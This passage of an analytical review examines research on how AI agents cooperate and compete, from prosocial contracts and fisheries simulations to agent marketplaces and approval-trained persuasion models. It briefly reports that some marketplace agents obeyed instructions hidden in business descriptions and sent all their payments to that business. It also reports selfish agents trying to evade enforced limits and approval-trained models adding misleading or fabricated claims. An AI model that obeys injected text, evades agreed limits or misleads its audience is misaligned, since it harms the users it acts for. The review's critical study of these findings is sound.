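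Huang and colleagues call this shortfall the *cooperation gap*. It is the best possible total minus the total at the best equilibrium under the rules, averaged over the situations that may arise. By their theorem, the gap is above zero for every available set of rules if, in some situations, none of those rules can make a best outcome an equilibrium.

The theorem follows almost directly from its condition that no best outcome is an equilibrium. The best equilibrium must then fall short of the best outcome, so the average shortfall must be positive. The paper is more informative about when the condition holds. It can hold when a defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, so that the rules must treat both alike, or when the temptation to defect is larger than the biggest fine the rules allow. If the rules can tell the relevant situations apart and the penalties are large enough, the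 theorem does not apply, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the contract that fines a defector 2 leaves no gap in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

Huang and colleagues also discuss an objection by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that people can write a good contract without describing future events. If people can forecast the possible payoffs and commit never to renegotiate, they can write the contract in terms of those payoffs. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists dispute these assumptions, especially that people can commit never to renegotiate.

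A positive gap may still be small. Without a contract, selfish players in the hidden-effort game both defect and get a total of 20 points, when the best possible total is 44. An ideal contract raises their total to 43.

Prosocial agents can close the last one. Slacking raises a player's own payoff by 2 and lowers the pair's total by 1, so an agent with λ above 2 will work hard if its partner does. The hidden-effort game requires more prosociality than the plain dilemma because slacking does less damage for each point it gains. The agents must also know which action is best. If the fishers can't tell a good month from a bad one either, they won't know how much to catch, even if they care about each other.

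### The hidden-effort experiment

Huang and colleagues tested five models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B) on stories adapted from GT-HarmBench. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff (selfish), told others to maximise the group's (prosocial), and gave a third set no goal. Some pairs could first negotiate an agreement, which was either left unenforced or turned into a program that enforced it. The agreements could not refer to effort.

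These are the percentages of hidden-effort Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the pair reached the best total:

| | Selfish | No goal given | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced agreement | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100 |
| Enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

In the ordinary version of the game, where effort plays no part, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Consistent with the theory, contracts closed most of the gap only when they could cover everything that mattered.

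The 39% understates what contracts achieved, though, because only the best outcome counts as a success, so a pair that got 43 of 44 points would fail. Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time, and their payoffs averaged 63% of what prosocial agents earned without any contract. That loss is still substantial, and larger than an ideal contract would leave in the example above.

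The middle column is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that developers must build agents to be prosocial. Models with no stated goal went from 9% to 89% after making an agreement that nobody enforced. They also worked hard, which the agreement could not require. The prompt may partly explain this, since a published example tells the agent to honour its commitment. Still, the result suggests that an agent that keeps to the spirit of its promises may do almost as well as one that maximises everyone's welfare.

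### The shared fishery

The other experiment extends GovSim, the shared-lake simulation by Piatti and colleagues. The five agents choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and talk about it. In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for the full year in 53% of runs across GovSim's three kinds of resource. Talking reduced overuse by 21%. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way made the resource last significantly longer.

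Huang and colleagues added contracts, which the agents adopted by majority vote, and varied the number of prosocial agents from zero to five. In half of the 900 runs the fish doubled every month, and in the other half their growth was random.

Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons, a fifth of the 600-ton maximum with steady growth. The lake also lasted about four months longer, and the catches were slightly more equal. Unenforced agreements added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by 28 tons when growth was steady and made no clear difference when growth was random.

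The enforced contracts failed mainly because the agents wrote bad ones. For example, one group of GPT-4o agents limited everyone to 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons, although a full lake can supply 10 tons each. Agents renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was clearly inefficient. Selfish agents also tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, even though the program would cut their catch back.

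This is useful evidence about how well models write contracts, but the steady-growth runs do not test the theorem. Huang and colleagues point out that a perfect contract was possible in those runs. A platform's owner could have supplied a contract capping each catch at 10 tons while the lake was full, and selfish agents would then have had little need for prosocial objectives.

Prosocial agents also made mistakes. In one set of five runs with random growth and enforced contracts, prosocial GPT-4o agents never let the lake's fish population collapse, but in three of the runs each agent caught only about one ton a month.

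### How prosocial are models by default?

Huang and colleagues also estimated λ for models given no goal or contract. They used the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is best only if the other player cooperates too. For each model, they looked for the λ and the amount of randomness that best explained its choices.

Four of the five models had a λ of about zero: 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and 0.00 for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma and Grok. A negative λ would have fitted GPT-5.4 Mini's choices better, which would make it more competitive than a selfish agent, but the method did not allow negative values. GPT-4o's λ was at least 4.1. Its choices were too random for the method to set an upper limit, which fits the earlier suspicion that some of its generosity was due to chance.

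These numbers come from one setting, where the prompt lists every payoff and the players cannot talk. Huang and colleagues included the payoffs to steer the models towards calculating, and adding payoffs made models more selfish in GT-HarmBench. Grok had a λ of zero here, yet it reached the best total in 59% of hidden-effort Prisoner's Dilemmas after an unenforced agreement, and Gemma did so in all of them. So we can't predict from a single λ how a model will treat others once it has made a promise.

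### The prompt and the score

The main weakness of these experiments is that the prosocial prompt defines the agents' reward as one of the researchers' own measures of success. In the fishery, if an agent caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, its reward was 50 under the prosocial prompt and 10 under the selfish prompt. The researchers then scored the groups by total catch, among other measures.

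In the one-round games, the prompt also listed the payoffs, so a prosocial agent only had to find the outcome with the largest sum. The 99.5% score in these games shows that models can follow this instruction, but not that a developer can train an agent to care about others when nobody supplies the payoffs. The fishery is a better test, because the agents still had to predict the stock and coordinate their catches.

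Huang and colleagues tested only the two extremes, an agent that ignores others and one that cares solely about the total. An ordinary user would probably want something in between. Huang and colleagues suggest making agents prosocial through training, or by strengthening the relevant features inside the model, but leave both for future work.

The games also avoided any conflict between total reward and fairness. They were designed so that both players working hard gave the highest total and the highest minimum, as the paper acknowledges. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma were raised from 3 to 5, mutual cooperation would still bring a total of 4, but one player exploiting the other would bring 5. Two agents that care only about the total would then choose the outcome in which one user gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Huang and colleagues exclude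 this case by defining a social dilemma as a game in which cooperating always raises the total. The benevolent agents in Clean Up had a similar result, with the most apples of any group in the table but one member who got none.

### Who exploits the prosocial agents?

Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict social dilemma, where an individual always gains by defecting, every player does better when all cooperate than when all defect. This is a good argument for everyone to adopt prosocial agents together, but not for a single user to go first, because a prosocial agent that meets a selfish one in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 0 and would have got 1 by defecting.

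They report that even one selfish agent can cause the fishery to collapse, and that it gains most when it is the only one exploiting the others. Piatti and colleagues had seen something similar when they added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35 tons. In one of the better runs, the four original members persuaded the newcomer to take less.

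*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) studied the same weakness in a variant of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players command armies and compete for territories called supply centres. In the standard game, the first to hold 18 centres wins. In the variant, each player earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units, and tries to earn as many points as possible by a fixed final year. All players can score well by disarming, but a disarmed player is easy to invade.

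Most of the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, achieved high Nash welfare against copies of themselves by disarming together. They were also highly exploitable by agents designed to take advantage of them. These models were instructed to maximise their own points, so an agent can have this weakness without a prosocial objective. It can affect any agent that disarms for the common good without being ready to respond to an attack.

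Agents can achieve high welfare without being exploitable. For a simplified board with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which everyone disarms in the first year, as long as the others respond to any attack by rearming and seizing the attacker's territory. Disarming earlier earns everyone more points, but the players must then be able to organise that response.

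Huang and colleagues propose that agents verify each other's disposition before working together. An agent could inspect another agent's code for the prosocial instruction and refuse to work with agents that lack it. The idea comes from open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read each other's code. They also mention the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities often protect shared resources by monitoring their members and punishing those who cheat.

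Verification could give selfish users a reason to choose prosocial agents. If prosocial agents cooperate only with each other, a user with a prosocial agent gets 2 when paired with another prosocial agent, while a user with a selfish agent gets 1. But the λ objective does not lead agents to refuse cooperation with selfish agents. An agent with λ above 1 would rather cooperate with a defector, for a combined payoff of 3, than defect, for a combined payoff of 2. The developer would have to add the refusal as a separate rule, so the proposal depends on more than the agents' concern for others.

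The check is also difficult. A company could show one prompt and run another, and the same prompt may affect two models differently. Even an honest inspection of the code would not show how the agent will behave, because current models' behavior depends so much on how a task is framed.

### When altruism makes traffic worse

Prosocial agents can also get stuck in a bad outcome when no agent is selfish. Suppose two drivers each have their own short road, which takes 10 minutes if one car uses it and 20 minutes if both do. Each driver can instead take a detour along the other driver's short road and a lane that takes another 15 minutes.

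If both drivers take the detour, each needs 25 minutes. If only one switches to the short road, that driver's trip falls to 20 minutes but the other's rises to 35, so the total rises from 50 minutes to 55. A selfish driver switches anyway, the other then does the same, and each needs only 10 minutes. A driver with λ above 1 stays on the detour to avoid delaying the other. If both do this, their combined travel time is 30 minutes longer than if both had switched.

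Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 that altruism can be harmful in congestion games, in which a limited number of players share resources that slow down with use. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) bounds the price of anarchy when delays grow in proportion to traffic. The bound is (5 + 4α) / (2 + α), where α now runs from 0 for selfish players to 1 for players who care only about the total. It rises from 5/2, the exact price of anarchy for selfish players, to 3 at α = 1, so the worst-case guarantee weakens as altruism increases.

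Huang and colleagues reply that these games are not social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. In the traffic example, the considerate choice depends on where the other driver is. They also prove that raising everyone's λ never destroys an efficient equilibrium that selfish players already had. Both drivers taking their short roads is still an equilibrium for altruists, but altruism also adds a bad equilibrium, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Two LLM agents that could talk would probably settle on the short roads, but agents that adjust one at a time, without a plan, might not.

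The effect can reverse in very large groups. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) cites a result that, when traffic consists of countless drivers who each have a negligible effect on the flow, the price of anarchy falls as altruism rises.

Altruistic vehicles can make congestion worse when they share roads with selfish drivers. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) considered a mix of fully altruistic vehicles, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and selfish human commuters. For a broad class of road networks, he calculated how much worse congestion can get than if everyone were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic, and vanishes as the altruistic share approaches none or all. A city that gradually replaced selfish drivers with altruistic cars would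 pass through that halfway point. Brown's results describe worst cases, and in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) look for the conditions under which altruists are guaranteed to reduce congestion.

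## When does competition among AI systems serve their users?

Companies can serve people well without caring about them, as long as dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. The same could be true of AI systems. A developer may be unable or unwilling to give an agent its user's goals, but competition for the user limits how badly the agent can treat her. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a user with a choice of several AI systems, none of which shares her goals, can do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system, meaning one with exactly her goals.

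### Biases that cancel out

Their example is a doctor who asks medical AI models what to prescribe. Each model aims for good treatment but also favours the drugs of the company that built or sponsored it.

A made-up example shows how competition can work out well for users. Suppose two manufacturers, one selling drug A and the other drug B, each have their own AI model. Half of the patients need A and half need B. The models can tell which drug a patient needs, but the doctor can't. She values prescribing the right drug at 8 and the wrong one at 6. Each manufacturer has the same values, plus 3 whenever she prescribes its own drug.

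| | Doctor | A's maker | B's maker | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs A, gets A | 8 | 11 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Patient needs A, gets B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Patient needs B, gets A | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Patient needs B, gets B | 8 | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |

Each manufacturer would like every patient to get its drug. But the average of their payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 1.5, because every prescription benefits exactly one of them.

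Suppose the doctor tries both models, keeps the better one and follows its advice. If each model always recommends its own company's drug, she averages 7 with either. Suppose she uses B's model, so A's maker averages 7. If A's maker now offers an honest model, the doctor switches to it because she gets 8, and A's maker averages 9.5. A's maker would average 10 if she prescribed A to everybody, but if its model recommended that, she would switch to an honest model from B's maker. Once one model is honest, the other company can't gain by offering a dishonest one.

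This no longer holds if one manufacturer has no model. Suppose B's maker has none, and the doctor can choose among ten models, all sponsored by A's maker. All ten can recommend A to everybody. Their sponsor averages 10 from this, compared with 9.5 from honest advice, so it has no reason to improve any of them. The number of models matters less than whether they are biased in different directions.

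### The condition and the proof

Let *u* be the user's payoff and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ the payoffs of the *k* providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action the user can take and every state of the world. In other words, some weighted average of the providers' goals comes within ε (epsilon) of hers, apart from a constant. In the medical example, both weights are ½ and ε is 0.

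At a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by switching to the advice that a perfectly aligned system would give. Each provider is therefore at least as well off as it would be if the user got that advice, so the weighted average of their payoffs is at least as high too. That average is within ε of the user's payoff in both cases, so the user is at most 2ε worse off than she would be with perfectly aligned advice.

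The user never has to calculate the average or know the weights. The providers' incentives do the work.

A bias that all the providers share does not cancel out, however. If every company profits when people spend longer talking to its model, every weighted average of their goals includes that interest, so adding more companies with the same business model would not help.

### What the theorem assumes about the user

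The proof assumes that perfect advice would lead the user to the same choices whichever provider gave it. Collina and colleagues give three results, each with a different way of ensuring this.

One result applies to a user who consults every system and makes the best possible use of what she learns. It requires that a single aligned system could lead her to exactly the right action, for example by giving her all its information. She would then take that action whichever system gave her the information.

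Another guarantee covers a less calculating user, who honestly reports what she currently thinks of each option and usually picks the one that looks best. An aligned system then only needs to teach her roughly how good each option is. This guarantee is weaker because her estimation errors and imperfect choices add to the 2ε. It also requires that her information and the systems' information overlap, so that knowing one makes the other less useful.

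The last result applies to a user who, like the doctor above, evaluates all the systems, picks the best and then uses only that one. It requires no assumption about how much an aligned system could teach her, and the loss is again at most 2ε.

For users to benefit from advice from systems with opposite biases, the providers have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. Each plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor calls everyone guilty, since the judge would convict on the odds alone. The defence lawyer calls all the innocent defendants innocent, but also half of the guilty ones.

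The judge averages 5/3 points with both lawyers' advice, compared with 2 if she had full information. She would average the same 5/3 if she ignored both lawyers and convicted everyone. A prosecutor who took the defence lawyer into account would gain by exposing the guilty defendants who were going free.

### Do real models meet the condition?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AI systems matches a person better than any single system does.

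- *Ethical judgements.* GPT-4.1-mini, with a prompt to answer as an everyday person, stood in for the human and scored 1,000 moral scenarios. The 100 "misaligned" systems were the same model with reworded prompts. The best weighted average had about 52% less error (mean squared difference) than the best single system.
- *Film ratings.* Here the target was people's real average ratings. The best weighted averages had 71–75% less error than the best of 100 AI raters. A plain average did worse than the best single rater, so the biases did not cancel in equal proportions.
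- *Opinion polls.* The researchers compared nine language models with 50 real respondents from each of four American survey panels. The best weighted combination consistently beat the best single model.

These results are encouraging but don't show that the condition holds in a real market. The theorem limits the largest error, while the tests measured average errors. More importantly, the tests compared opinions, but the theorem concerns what providers want. A company's model might rate films exactly as you do while the company profits from your watching more of them.

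Collina and colleagues also calculated the equilibria of small markets with up to five or six AI systems, without using language models. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, she gained significantly when a second system joined the first.

The original theorem covers one user, or many users who all want the same thing. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers users with different goals. If providers can tailor their models to each user, a similar condition protects every user, because the providers compete for each one separately. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, as with open-weight models that anyone can download, the same condition allows equilibria in which users learn nothing useful from the models. A provider may withhold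 information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

A stronger condition can protect users even then. It requires some providers to have goals close to weighted sums of the users' goals, and the proof needs further assumptions about the conversations. Collina and colleagues compared the two conditions on opinion data and found errors about 40% larger for the stronger one.

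### A simulated market with AI buyers

People may let an AI agent choose between competing businesses for them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents make this choice in a simulated market developed at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses.

A typical customer wants a particular dish from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks the restaurants' agents about details, receives offers and pays. If the purchase meets every requirement, the customer's payoff is the value of the order minus the price. If anything is missing, the customer gets no value but still pays the price. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the items and add up all customers' payoffs to get consumer welfare, a measure of consumer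 surplus.

When every agent automatically received the three best-matching businesses, several models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when agents had to write their own search queries, but the leading proprietary models still did better than either picking at random among the businesses with the right items or picking the cheapest of them.

In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, agents did worse when the search gave them more options. A web page about the project gives approximate figures for searches that returned 3 or 100 businesses. The optimum was about 2,200.

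| Customers' agents | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 91% → 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 84% → 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 82% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | 77% → 61% |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 70% → 66% |

(For GPT-5 with 100 results, the web page gives 1,400 in its text and about 1,100 in its description of the chart. The lower figure fits the 44% fall reported by Bansal and colleagues, who ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.)

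An agent with 100 results could ignore 97 of them, so the losses come from how the agents handled the extra options. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred businesses per customer and still made worse choices than it had with three results. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

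The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. In one set of tests, GPT-4o did so every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and they warn that businesses would then compete on speed instead of quality or price. The smallest advantage they report was 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors.

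The bias is probably real, but these numbers don't establish how much it harms customers. Bansal and colleagues do not report a test in which a fast, poor offer competed with a slow, good one. If the offers were about equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. The published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 purchases.

When a business hid instructions to the customer's agent in its description, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to this and to fake awards and reviews.

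The businesses in this market did not learn from lost sales or improve their products, so the experiment tests whether agents can find a good deal among competitors, not whether competition leads businesses to offer better deals. But whether competition improves deals depends on whether agents can find them, since a business gains little from a better offer if buyers' agents don't wait to see it.

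### Cheaper search and deeper search

*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, studies what happens when agents search well. It models a market in which customers arrive one after another. Before buying, each customer can pay to check whether a firm meets her needs, and the platform passes the results on to later customers. If a good firm fails its first few checks by bad luck, later customers may stop considering it, so nobody collects the evidence that would restore its reputation.

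When prices are fixed, cheaper checks never reduce consumer surplus in the long run, because customers spend less on search and find it worthwhile to give an unlucky firm more chances.

Deeper checks can backfire if the platform records only whether a provider passed. Suppose agents used to ask caterers only about their menus and now also ask whether they are free on the customer's date. A good caterer will fail more often. Later customers who see only the failure can't tell whether the problem was the food or the date, and they may give up on a caterer who would have suited them. In the version of the model where a single payment covers all the checks, this problem disappears if the platform records the result of each check.

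Lucier and colleagues simulated 15 firms, five checks and 5,000 customers. When the platform recorded every result, customers were still willing to consider an average of 13.3 firms at the end, and welfare was 0.92. When it recorded only whether a firm had passed overall, the average was 6.7 firms and welfare was 0.76. Even with the poorer records, deeper checks raised welfare in the main simulation, so they can lower welfare but usually don't.

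Deeper checks can also hurt customers when firms set their own prices, even if every good firm stays in the market. The checks leave a customer with fewer firms that suit her, and those firms can charge her more because they have fewer rivals.

The model assumes that customers search in the best possible way given what they know. Agents that get confused by long lists or take the first offer would not get all of these benefits.

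### When more accurate models serve users worse

Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* that users can be worse off when all the competing models become more accurate.

Suppose three companies offer models that answer a yes-or-no question about each user, such as whether she will like a certain song. The right answer is "yes" for 60% of users and "no" for 40%, but the models can't tell the users apart. The best a single model can do is answer "yes" for everybody, which is wrong for 40%.

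If all three companies answered "yes", each would get a third of the users. A company that switched to "no" would attract the 40% for whom "no" is right, so one company switches. Every user can then find a model that is right about her, so the error rate among users falls to zero.

Now suppose better data lets the models distinguish two groups of equal size. "No" is right for 60% of the first group, and "yes" is right for 80% of the second. The best single model is now wrong for 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 30% overall, down from 40%.

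Under competition, the first group still gets both answers. In the second group, a company that switched to "no" would attract only 20% of the users, less than the third it already has, so all three models answer "yes". No model gives the right answer to the users in that group who needed a "no", who make up 10% of all users. The error rate among users therefore rises from 0 to 10%, even though each model can be more accurate than before.

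In this simple version, a minority gets a model that suits it only if it makes up more than 1/*m* of its group, where *m* is the number of companies. With six companies, the 20% minority would be worth pursuing, and the error rate would return to zero.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations where models sorted 50,000 images into ten classes. Users did better in markets built on an image-recognition network called ResNet18 than in markets built on another called VGG16, although a single model built on ResNet18 made more errors than one built on VGG16. Users did better with ResNet18 for every number of companies tested, from three to eight.

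In the example with two groups, competition still served users better than a monopoly would have. Three competing companies left 10% of users with a wrong answer, and a single company would have left 30%. But a model's accuracy when tested alone is a poor proxy for what users get from a market, because the models in the example served users best when they disagreed, and better data made them more alike.

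The example also depends on users being able to tell which model is right about them. That is realistic for songs, which people can listen to, but less so for medical or legal advice.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The same difficulty affects the alignment theorem, which assumes that users either draw the right conclusions from the systems' output or evaluate each system correctly. To compare two medical models, a doctor would have to follow many patients, perhaps for years. If she can't tell good advice from bad, a provider loses nothing by giving her bad advice. People may also fail to notice when their own agent gets them a worse deal, as a later section describes.

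The theorem also assumes that each provider commits in advance to how its model will behave. This assumption fits reasonably well for a model that stays the same after release, but not for one that serves users well during a trial period and then changes.

Even a perfect result protects only the user. In the medical example, the user is the doctor, so the patients' interests count only as far as she cares about them. If she cares more about short appointments than about side effects, competing models will help her keep appointments short.

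Finally, providers must act independently. Suppose A's maker gains 9 instead of 3 from each prescription of its drug, and that all these payoffs are in money. The biases still cancel if B's maker gets three times the weight, since ¼ × 9 = ¾ × 3, so the theorem still promises the doctor honest advice. Honest advice gives A's maker 12.5 on average and B's maker 9.5. If the doctor prescribed A to everybody, they would get 16 and 7. A's maker could therefore pay B's maker 3 to withdraw its model, and both companies would come out ahead, with 13 and 10. The doctor would get 7 instead of 8. (Agents can also coordinate on prices, which a later section covers.)

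## When does competition among AI systems make outcomes worse?

Competition protected the doctor in the last section because she could tell good advice from bad. Shoppers, voters and news readers often can't check what they read, so a system that competes for their approval may learn to write whatever they approve of, whether or not it is true. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked for this effect by training two small language models on the messages that simulated audiences preferred.

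### Training on what an audience likes

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, have about 8 billion parameters each. They wrote sales pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with short biographies. (One of the published examples is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.) Each member of the audience wrote down some thoughts about both versions and chose one. El and Zou used these reactions in two ways:

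- *Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the version that most of the audience chose and discards the other. The model then trains on the winning text and on the reasoning it had written beforehand.
- *Text feedback* does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 people thought. If several shoppers praised a pitch for mentioning battery life, the model can learn which part of the pitch worked, and not only that it won.

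Afterwards, the trained and untrained versions of each model wrote about 1,024 new items, and the simulated audience chose between them. If training had no effect, the trained version would win 50% of these contests. In sales, the trained Llama won about 56% with either method, but the trained Qwen won only 50–51%. In elections, both won 52–55%. In social media, Qwen won 55–58% and Llama 52–53%.

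El and Zou describe these gains as increases in sales, vote share and engagement. However, every simulated shopper had to buy one of two products, so total sales could not rise, and the experiment measures how often one text beats another.

### How much did harmful content increase?

El and Zou had GPT-4o check every message for harmful content with a set of yes-or-no questions, which they call probes. These are the shares of messages that it flagged before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets:

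| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| "Disinformation" in campaigns | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| "Disinformation" in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) |

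The best-known result is the 188.6% rise in disinformation. Training increased Qwen's flagged posts from 17 to 49 out of 1,024. The same training lowered Llama's rate, although it remained higher than Qwen's.

Averaging relative changes makes the overall effect look larger than it was. El and Zou report an average rise of 71.1% in disinformation on social media across both models and both training methods. But the average share of flagged posts rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, or by about 11%. The average of relative changes is higher because Qwen's large percentage increase from a low starting point outweighs Llama's smaller percentage decrease from a high one.

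The disinformation probe tests only whether a message contains numbers that are not in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This error matters in a news report, but many readers would expect "disinformation" to mean something worse. The populism probe checks for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which may be divisive without being false. When humans reviewed 20 messages per probe, their labels mostly matched GPT-4o's, though GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages they considered unsafe encouragement.

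El and Zou count increases in nine of ten cases, which matches the table if each combination of a model and a probe is one case. The only exception is disinformation in Llama's posts. Counting the two training methods separately gives 18 increases out of 20.

Most of the individual changes are small enough to be due to chance. Misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,024 for Qwen and from about 23 to 27 for Llama. By a rough calculation that treats the messages as independent, only Qwen's rise in invented numbers is clearly larger than chance would explain. Nine of the ten changes go in the same direction, which is better evidence than any single change. But each average comes from three runs that repeated GPT-4o's check and not the training, so we can't tell from them how much the results would vary if El and Zou trained the models again.

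In their summary, El and Zou also pair numbers from different training runs. They report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misleading pitches by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from training with text feedback. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

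The paper's appendix repeats the experiment with a second simulated audience, for which GPT-4o-mini received each person's age, sex, education, income and type of home area instead of a biography. The trained models again beat the untrained ones, mostly by wider margins. But harmful content rose in only 13 of 20 combinations of model, method and probe. Misleading pitches and populist language increased in every combination, while encouragement of unsafe acts fell in three out of four. So the models could become more popular without becoming more harmful in every respect, and the kind of harm depended on the audience.

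### What real people preferred

El and Zou also tested the new sales pitches on real people. They showed paid participants 49 pairs of pitches, each with one by the untrained Llama and one by Llama after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is close to its win rate with simulated shoppers.

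According to the test, the result would have a probability of about 1 in 6,000 if people had no real preference. This overstates the evidence, because the test treats all 925 choices as independent, when they came from only 38 people judging the same 49 pairs. The preference is probably real, but the test covers only one model and one task.

It also doesn't show that people fell for deception. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of this model's pitches as misleading, so about one of the 49 would have been flagged. People mostly liked the new pitches for other reasons, and better writing may even benefit buyers if it helps them choose a product. El and Zou did not measure whether buyers ended up with products that suited them.

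Simulated shoppers may also be easier to please than real ones. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites research in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. Real customers can return a product or write a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated information, which would discourage fabrication.

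### Was competition the cause?

El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so their experiment tests what happens when a developer optimises a model for approval. It provides much less evidence about rivalry, because during training the two competing messages came from the same model and no rival seller learned to respond. A company without competitors could use the same method to get more out of its customers.

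A comparison with models trained on versions picked at random would show how much of the harm comes from fine-tuning itself. A second comparison, with models trained on the versions that left readers best informed, would show whether the problem is learning from an audience at all or learning only what the audience likes. Researchers would also need to train rival models repeatedly in response to each other to observe the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou warn about.

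A much larger experiment suggests that optimising an AI system for persuasion can do harm even when it has no competitor. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. In one version, a second model predicted which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. With open models, this moved opinion by a further 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

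But the same study contains evidence against a general trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness didn't change significantly. Their method is similar to rejection fine-tuning, since both train a model to imitate successful messages. The accuracy gain may have come partly from imitating larger models, because some of the earlier conversations were with GPT-4o.

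The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims, and more of these were wrong. The false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, either. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. If the errors are only a by-product, developers may be able to remove many of them without making the models much less persuasive.

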